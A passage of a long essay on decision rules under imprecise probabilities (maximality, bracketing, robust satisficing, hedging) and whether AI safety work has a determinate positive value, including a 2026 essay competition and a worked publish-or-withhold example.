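In 2026 the forum invited essays against the argument. PhilEvents' *CFP* advertised smaller prizes for the best essays and up to $50,000 for a decisive critique or a genuinely original solution. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) reports that the competition received 76 essays and that the judges withheld the large prize because the winners had not significantly changed their minds. The competition's announcement lists the judges as DiGiovanni, Mogensen and Clifton. They were well placed to spot misunderstandings, but all three had written or acted on similar arguments, so their verdict is weak evidence that the critics failed.

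Elliott Thornley won first place with an argument about third options. In the earlier example, A is worth 10 and 0 under the two functions, B is worth 0 and 10, and C is worth 4 under both. Maximality permits C. But a coin toss between A and B is worth 5 under both functions, so even someone who can't compare A with B is justified in preferring the toss to C. If people can find real options like C, DiGiovanni is wrong that no action is ever preferable to another. Thornley also tries to identify options like A, which are best under at least one function, and recommends choosing among those.

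Clifton called this a neat argument, but thought that being best under a single function gives an option very little support. Continuing to work for a relatively responsible AI company might be the best option under one function and terrible under another, where the better choice is to leave and campaign for a pause. He also doubted people could tell in practice which options are like A and which are like C.

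Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, objects that maximality is too abrupt. If a thousand probability functions favour a project and one opposes it, the rule treats the project no differently than if they had split evenly. He proposes degrees of preference. One of his measures divides the difference between the midpoints of two options' intervals by the sum of their half-widths. A project worth between −1 and +3 has a midpoint of 1 and a half-width of 2, so it scores 0.5 against doing nothing, which is worth exactly 0. A score of 1 means the intervals just touch.

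Mogensen found the objections to maximality important, but he wasn't sure what a degree of preference means when the question is whether to prefer A to B. Clifton thought the edges of anyone's interval were too fuzzy to yield a score. The midpoint is also sensitive to outliers. If one more function assigns the same project −9, the interval runs from −9 to +3 and the score falls from 0.5 to −0.5, no matter how many other functions assign it a positive value.

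The other second-place essay, by an entrant using the name Impartial Partially, defends a form of bracketing, which means setting aside the effects one is clueless about. The entrant argues that altruistic reasons come from individual people, so after setting aside those whose prospects are unclear, an act is preferable if it is better for someone and worse for no one. DiGiovanni said the essay moved him towards this form of bracketing, but he doubted that it would give practical guidance. A donation to a malaria charity seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and the balance among them is still unclear.

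Another shortlisted essay disputes the empirical premise, arguing that people work to remove harms, if only out of self-interest, but have no matching incentive to remove benefits. An action such as educating someone, which makes people better at noticing and correcting mistakes, should then keep more of its good effects than its bad ones. This asymmetry is real, and it would help safety work whose side effects people can repair. It is less reassuring about the outcomes that worry safety researchers most, since nobody can correct a mistake after extinction or a permanent takeover.

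### Which probability functions belong in the set

Much of the remaining disagreement is about how to decide how wide the set of probability functions should be. One participant in the *AMA* thread asked DiGiovanni for his standard. He might include every function that the evidence doesn't rule out, or only those that some identified consideration supports. The first standard produces very wide sets, but it gives the wrong answer for Joyce's urn of paired coins. The second produces narrower sets, but then every reason to include a pessimistic function is one people have already thought of and can weigh like any other.

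DiGiovanni said that he held neither view exactly, and that nobody, including defenders of precise credences, has a complete standard for setting them. He sets credences much as those defenders do, and when a choice among candidates seems arbitrary, he includes them all. He also said that general evidence that people discover considerations in a biased way is enough to justify treating unknown consequences as lopsided, even if nobody can name those consequences.

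The participant then asked whether that evidence limits how lopsided the undiscovered consequences could be. The answer could determine whether a project is worth doing. Suppose a project's known effects are worth +0.5, and biased discovery could plausibly hide no more than 0.3 in either direction. The total lies between +0.2 and +0.8, so the project is worth doing. If the hidden part could be as large as 0.6, the total lies between −0.1 and +1.1, and its sign is undetermined. The thread contains no answer, and the ranges in the case study can't be used to find one because DiGiovanni made them up.

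## How to choose when the sign is unknown

People have to choose their work before anyone settles how wide the set of probability functions should be. Philosophers and forum writers have proposed several rules for choosing, and these rules lead to different decisions about AI safety work.

### Acting on a best guess

*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) discusses the philosopher John Broome's advice on climate policy. Broome accepts that the evidence doesn't fix the probabilities that policy depends on, but he recommends using expected value anyway and tells policymakers to "do your best with probabilities and values". A safety researcher who follows this advice makes her best estimates of how much a project lowers the risk of catastrophe, how many weeks it brings powerful AI forward and how much harm each of those weeks does. She goes ahead if the expected benefit is greater than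 the expected harm.

To be consistent, she has to include far-fetched possibilities too. Suppose the effects she can picture add up to +1, but she sees a one-in-a-thousand chance that her method will help lock cruel values into every later AI, which would be worth −5,000. The total is then about −4. If the chance is one in ten thousand, the total is +0.5. Nobody can tell those two chances apart for an event like this. Many people who care about the far future leave out the strangest possibilities because they seem absurd. Clifton points out that they then need to explain why they don't leave out the rest of the far future as well.

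Mogensen and Thorstad object that the best option on one guess may be disastrous on another that the evidence also allows. This applies to the calculations for RLHF, in which the same research raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depending on how much a later week is worth.

The shortlisted essay that defends cancelling also defends relying on best guesses. It notes that mathematicians often sense that a conjecture is true long before anyone can prove it, so a judgement can rest on good reasons that the person can't state. That is true, but mathematicians learn whose hunches to trust because they eventually see proofs, and nobody gets that kind of correction for judgements about the next million years.

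### Permitting whatever nothing beats

If safety work and its alternatives are incomparable, maximality permits a researcher to stay in the field, leave it or campaign against it. The rule excludes only clear waste, such as an expensive version of a project when a cheaper one has all the same effects. It therefore gives very little guidance to a funder deciding where to send money.

Two stricter rules use only the extremes of the range. One ranks options by their lowest expected value, so a project worth between −1 and +3 ranks below doing nothing, which is worth 0. The other, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, ranks options by a weighted average of their lowest and highest expected values. With equal weights, the project scores +1 and ranks above doing nothing, but with only 20% of the weight on the highest value, it scores −0.2 and ranks below. The evidence doesn't determine the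 weights. Mogensen and Thorstad object that both rules ignore every moderate probability function.

The rule that ranks options by lowest value also gives different answers depending on whether the researcher ranks changes or whole outcomes. Suppose the world is worth −50 if AI is dangerous and 0 if it is safe, and her project adds 3 in the first case and subtracts 1 in the second. The worst change is −1 with the project and 0 without it, so the rule favors doing nothing. But the worst outcome is −47 with the project and −50 without it, so the rule then favors going ahead.

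### Setting aside what one cannot weigh

*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni et al., 2025) develops a common intuition into a rule. Under this rule, a person who can't weigh some of the effects of her choice should set those effects aside, or "bracket" them, and decide based on the rest.

Their example simplifies Mogensen's choice between bed nets and wishes. Nets are worth 10 to a child who would otherwise catch malaria, and a wish is worth 1 to a sick child. Future generations get −100 if resources run out and +50 if they don't. The chance that resources run out is 30% if the donor pays for the wish. If she pays for nets, it could be anything from 30% to 80%, because the survivors may add to the population. The total expected value of the wish is 1 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 6, and that of the nets is between −60 and +15. Maximality permits either donation. Bracketing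 sets future generations aside and favors the nets, which are worth 10 to the wish's 1.

The donor holds only that distant effects she can't compare give her no reason to choose either way. She doesn't assume that these effects cancel out, and she still thinks they may be enormous. She also doesn't claim that nets have the higher expected value overall.

Kollin and colleagues describe two versions of bracketing. Bottom-up bracketing looks at each affected person separately, drops everyone for whom it is unclear which option is better, and adds up the effects on the rest. This can favor an option that is certain to be worse overall. Suppose option A gives Ann 1 for certain and gives 10 to either Ben or Cara, depending on an event whose probability nobody can estimate. Option B gives Ann nothing and gives 20 to whichever of Ben and Cara would get nothing under A. It is unclear which option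 is better for Ben, and likewise for Cara, so the rule drops both and favors A because it is better for Ann. But B is worth 20 in total and A only 11, however the event turns out.

Top-down bracketing avoids this by looking for the largest groups of people for whom, taken together, it is clear which option is better. Here it is clear that B is better for the three people taken together, so the rule picks B. Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer the top-down version. Impartial Partially (2026) defends the bottom-up version in *Bottom-Up Bracketing*.

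There can be several such groups, and they may support different choices. Clifton gives the example of a campaign against eating meat, which spares farmed animals but may increase the number of wild animals, whose lives may be bad. The effects on farmed animals count in favour of the campaign and the effects on wild animals count against it, so bracketing gives no answer.

Bracketing can also rank options in a circle. Suppose that for people alive now, A is better than B by 1 and B is better than C by 1, so A is better than C by 2. Suppose also that it is unclear which option in the first two pairs is better for people in the distant future, but that C is clearly better for them than A by at least 8. Then C beats A, even though A beats B and B beats C. Kollin and colleagues reply that the ranking describes what to choose, not what is better. They suggest a rule for choosing among all three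 at once that permits any of them but forbids a slightly worse copy of one. They also extend bracketing to sequences of choices so that nobody trades in a circle at a loss. Clifton says that this extension doesn't yet cover decisions about gathering information that would change which effects a person can weigh.

The most serious difficulty is how to divide up the effects. DiGiovanni notes that a donor might be confident that nets save lives and clueless about everything else. She could just as well be confident that nets, by raising the risk of extinction, make one particular future full of happy people slightly less likely, and clueless about everything else. The first division favours the donation and the second opposes it. Dividing effects by person seems morally natural, but almost any act changes who will be born, so it is hard to compare what two options do for a given future person.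 Dividing them by regions of space and time gives clearer answers, but Clifton concedes that a region of space doesn't seem to matter morally.

Kollin and colleagues conclude that bracketing favours causes that help soon, because we can often tell what would be better for some people in the near future but seldom for people in the far future. A funder who agreed would move money from AI safety to global health or animal welfare. One reader objected that many people expect AI to kill the recipients of bed nets within years, so the funder can't set AI risk aside along with the far future. DiGiovanni replied that someone would still have to show that a particular project lowers that risk, and that it helps those people more than the best animal welfare work helps animals. Both claims concern the next few decades, so evidence on spillover and racing is of some use in judging them.

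### Good enough under most assumptions

Analysts who plan for floods, energy and climate often face probabilities they can't estimate. Many recommend robust satisficing. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) describes this as asking what outcome would be good enough, then choosing the option that produces it under the widest set of circumstances.

Mogensen and Thorstad describe how David Robalino and Robert Lempert, researchers associated with the American policy institute RAND, applied the method to greenhouse gases. Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-saving technology, and the two combined. They simulated each policy in 1,611 possible futures and measured its regret, which is how much worse it did than the best policy for that future. The combination could beat the tax alone if people's preferences differed and the technology got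 cheaper with scale or people learned by using it. The method's last step is to search for futures in which the recommended policy fails and revise the recommendation.

A safety funder could simulate many futures, varying how much spillover a project has, how fast rivals respond and how much a later week is worth. She would then support projects that do tolerably well in most of them.

Whether "most" of a range is harmful depends on how the funder measures the range. Suppose a safety method does good unless it brings powerful AI forward by more than four weeks, and the evidence allows anything from 1 to 16 weeks. If the funder counts weeks evenly, 80% of the range is harmful. If she counts doublings evenly (1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8, 8 to 16), half of it is. Choosing one way of counting looks much like assigning probabilities to the probabilities, and averaging over those produces a single probability,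 which the decision rule was meant to avoid.

Mogensen and Thorstad reply that their worry applies only if exactly one function in the set is correct and the funder doesn't know which. If the evidence supports only the whole set, then a measure of how much of the set favours an option isn't a probability. They aren't sure how many people will find this convincing, and the planners themselves often write about unknown probabilities, which suggests that there is a correct one to know.

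The choice also depends heavily on what counts as "good enough". In the earlier example, three options are worth 10 and 0, 0 and 10, and 4 and 4 under two probability functions. If 3 is good enough, only the third option succeeds under both functions. If 6 is good enough, the third option fails under both. Mogensen and Thorstad defend looking for a satisfactory option, rather than the one that is most often best, by comparing the functions to voters. In approval voting, people mark every candidate they find acceptable, so a candidate most people accept may beat one a minority loves.

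### Simple rules and strategies meant to last

Thorstad and Mogensen (2020), in *Heuristics for clueless agents*, argue that someone who can't tell which option is best may still be rational in using a simple procedure, or heuristic, that ignores possible long-run effects. Such procedures help her avoid paralysis and endless calculation. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, published by the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, gives the example of officials planning flood walls, who test designs against many possible futures and then revise both the designs and the futures they consider. A safety funder's heuristic might be to support work that fixes a known fault and avoid work that a sales team would want.

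The forum post *Why expect "heuristics" to be robust to unknown unknowns?* asks why a procedure that works for local problems should also work for the whole future. DiGiovanni discusses this question in his fourth post, where he also covers other strategies that people call robust.

One argument for simple rules is that long chains of reasoning are more likely to contain a mistake, so direct effects should dominate. DiGiovanni answers that the number of indirect effects matters too. If each extra step halves the probability of an effect but triples the number of effects, their combined weight grows by half with every step. The indirect effects could still cancel out, but that needs a separate argument.

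Another strategy is to copy what has worked. Tomasik suggests that an altruist in 1800 would have done well to promote peace, philosophical reflection and wise institutions. DiGiovanni accepts this as weak evidence for promoting them now. Those causes succeeded over two centuries through ordinary social and economic forces, and space settlement or superhuman AI may work quite differently. Whether the causes did good also depends on the goal. Modern philosophy would look disastrous to someone in 1800 who wanted to save souls, and someone who cares about animals could object that stable, prosperous societies also built factory farms.

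Many safety researchers focus on lock-in events, such as extinction or a permanent AI takeover, that fix the course of the future. Such an event may come soon enough to influence, and its value seems easy to judge. DiGiovanni considers this one of the strongest approaches, but still inadequate. Suppose a project moves 10 points of probability from a future ruled by rogue AI to one ruled by benevolent humans, and 1 point from the rogue future to one ruled by malevolent humans. If the benevolent future is 1 unit better than the rogue one and the malevolent future is 2 units worse, the project is worth 0.1 × 1 − 0.01 × 2 = +0.08. If the benevolent future is only 0.1 units better, the project is worth 0.01 − 0.02 = −0.01. A project can therefore do net harm even when ten of the eleven points it moves go to the benevolent future, if that future is only slightly better than the rogue one.

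Another strategy is to build capacity, which means increasing the money, knowledge or influence of people who will share one's values later. Its most public form, movement building, has the same drawbacks as the warnings about AI. DiGiovanni adds that helping the United States win a race in AI might strengthen liberal democracy but also make it more likely that someone loses control of an AI. The less public forms are saving money and doing research without publishing much of it.

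### Waiting and learning more

When the sign of an action is unknown, waiting for more evidence can help if the evidence is accurate enough. Take again the project that gains or loses 10, with a chance of success between 45% and 55%. Suppose a study could predict the result correctly 60% of the time, and the funder goes ahead only if the prediction is good. The expected value is then 10 × 0.45 × 0.6 − 10 × 0.55 × 0.4 = +0.5 at the lower end of the range and +1.5 at the upper end, so the study is worth doing under every probability function, although the project alone isn't. If the study is right only 52% of the time, the value at the lower end is −0.3. The study's accuracy has to exceed 55% for the value to be positive under every function, and nobody can measure the accuracy of predictions about the far future.

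Waiting also has side effects. DiGiovanni imagines someone who saves money for later, and others who follow her example and so fail to fund something urgent and good. Research on what to do may draw attention to an option that turns out worse than the default. Side effects like these can matter even if they sound trivial, as several have in the history of AI. If the delay caused by the study in the example could be worth anything between −1 and +1, the study's advantage of 0.5 is no longer enough to decide whether to do it.

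In AI, waiting may also mean losing the chance to act. A funder who waits ten years to learn whether a safety method helps may get the answer after companies have built the systems the method was for. Waiting is most attractive before irreversible decisions, such as publishing a method, because a researcher who waits can still publish later.

### Spreading the bets

Karnofsky has argued for worldview diversification, which means dividing resources among causes that look best on different moral and factual assumptions. His reason is that returns diminish, so the first million dollars spent on a cause usually does more good than the hundredth. Suppose the benefit from each of ten causes is a weight multiplied by the square root of the share it receives, and one cause has a weight of 5 while the others have 1. Giving that cause everything yields 5, while the best division gives it about 74%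 and yields about 5.8.

One forum writer said he no longer knew whether AI safety work was good in expectation, and recommended that people diversify, earn money to donate, or help altruists choose better. A commenter replied that the writer was switching between two positions. If he thought safety work slightly more likely to help than to harm, it deserved some funding, but if he was clueless about its sign, he had no more reason to fund it than to fund its opposite. The writer conceded that he was clueless about the sign.

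The objection is right about that version of the argument. In the sum above, if a cause's weight could be anywhere from −1 to 5, the share it should receive could be anywhere from nothing to 74%. Diminishing returns affect how much to give to a good cause, but they can't make a cause good when its sign is undetermined.

A better argument for a mixed portfolio is that it can hedge. Suppose early work on alignment is worth +3 if an earlier AI does little extra harm and −1 if it does a lot, while a campaign for delay is worth −1 in the first case and +3 in the second. Neither project has a determinate sign, but splitting a grant equally between them is worth +1 in both cases. This hedges in much the same way as Thornley's coin toss between two options. It works only if the projects' possible harms occur under different assumptions, so two safety methods that would both do harm by hastening AI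 would not hedge each other. The portfolio's sign would also become undetermined again if we added a third assumption under which both halves fail, such as a hostile reaction to campaigners and researchers alike.

### Honesty and not causing harm

Someone who can't choose based on consequences can still act on the other reasons DiGiovanni mentions, such as integrity and ordinary decency. A safety researcher should then report weak results as weak, keep her promises and refuse to help with something she believes is reckless, whether or not this makes the overall consequences better. DiGiovanni has also extended bracketing to moral theories. If one theory can't rank two options and another can, a person who gives some credence to both may follow the one that can.

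Karnofsky defends the same conduct on consequentialist grounds, arguing that following common-sense morality often leads to unexpectedly good outcomes. But his argument rests on past experience of ordinary situations, so, as with other heuristics, it is unclear whether it applies to unfamiliar ones. Someone who is honest because honesty is right doesn't face that question.

These reasons exclude some conduct but seldom help choose between acceptable projects. A funder with $30 million can be honest about any of a hundred grants. The duty not to cause harm is also unclear when the harm depends on other people's choices. A duty that covered every risk of an investor misusing a discovery would forbid almost all research, while one that covered only the harm a researcher does herself would let her publish anything. Most people would want something in between, which takes into account how likely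 the misuse is and how well she could foresee it, but applying that duty again requires judgements about consequences.

### Measures that narrow the range

Practical steps can sometimes make the sign clear without a new decision theory. If the researcher cuts the harm from a backfire by a fifth, to 8, the project with a 45% to 55% chance of success has an expected value between +0.1 and +1.9, so it is worth doing under every probability function. If the chance of success ranged from 30% to 70%, the researcher would have to cut the harm by more than half.

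The most common approach has been to choose work with little capability spillover, as in some of the research on detecting unusual inputs. This approach depends on measuring capability well, and academic tests did not show InstructGPT's gain in usefulness. Work that even sceptics accept as harmless, such as the bit-flip analysis, may also do little to prevent a catastrophe.

Researchers and companies have also delayed or limited publication. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released larger versions in stages until November. Two graduate students published their own copy in August. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, so the short delay may have prevented very little. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute stopped publishing most of its new research by default, partly to avoid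 speeding up AI. Two years later it announced that this research had largely failed. Keeping results private probably limited spillover, but it also prevented outsiders from checking or improving the work. Stafford and colleagues' race model supports a more selective policy of holding back only partial safety improvements.

A researcher who aims at smaller, checkable effects can learn from the results. Anyone could verify, for example, that rivals published safety policies like Anthropic's and that Anthropic later weakened its own. But aiming at smaller effects doesn't shrink the work's other effects, so it narrows the range only for someone who values the near-term result for its own sake or who accepts bracketing.

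A project's backers can also agree in advance on what would count as backfiring. Open Philanthropy planned to ask whether OpenAI was a positive force, but the question was too vague, because people who disagreed about OpenAI could answer it either way. A better test would be an event with a date, such as a company using the method to launch a product it had previously held back. The backers also have to keep the agreement when doing so is to their disadvantage, which Anthropic did not do with its pledge to pause.

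### One method under four rules

Suppose a researcher has found a method that makes models both safer and easier to sell. She can publish it in full, share it privately with the safety teams of a few companies, or withhold it. The table gives invented values for each choice. The second column covers only people who use AI in the next few years. The remaining columns give the total for everyone under three probability functions, which differ in the expected harm from powerful AI arriving sooner.

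| Option | Near-term users | Total, little harm | Total, some harm | Total, much harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish in full | +1 | +9 | +2 | −5 |
| Share privately | +0.5 | +3 | +1 | +0.2 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If she uses a best guess and thinks the three functions are equally likely, publishing is worth 2 and sharing privately is worth 1.4, so she publishes. If she gives the pessimistic function half the weight and splits the rest evenly, publishing is worth 0.25 and sharing privately is worth 1.1, so she shares privately. She and a colleague with the same evidence could easily choose different weights.

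Maximality permits publishing and sharing, since each is better than the other under at least one function. It forbids withholding, because sharing is better under all three functions.

Under bracketing, she sets aside the later effects of publishing because she can't compare them with those of the alternatives, and she publishes for the sake of near-term users. This result depends on how she groups the people affected. Suppose she thinks publishing is certainly worse, by 2, for the people who will be alive when powerful AI arrives, because they will have less time to prepare. The largest group for which she can clearly compare publishing with withholding then includes both them and the near-term users. Publishing is worth 1 to the near-term users but −1 to the group as a whole, so it ranks below withholding.

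To use robust satisficing, she has to specify what total is good enough. If any positive total is good enough, sharing succeeds under all three functions, publishing under two, and withholding under none, so she shares.

Sharing does well here because its worst total is +0.2. If a leak or a rival's quick imitation lowered that total to −0.5, maximality would permit withholding again, and sharing and publishing would each be good enough under two of the three functions. The researcher could learn more about that number than about the distant future by asking how many people would see the method, how long another laboratory would take to find it, and whether the companies had held back any product because they lacked it.
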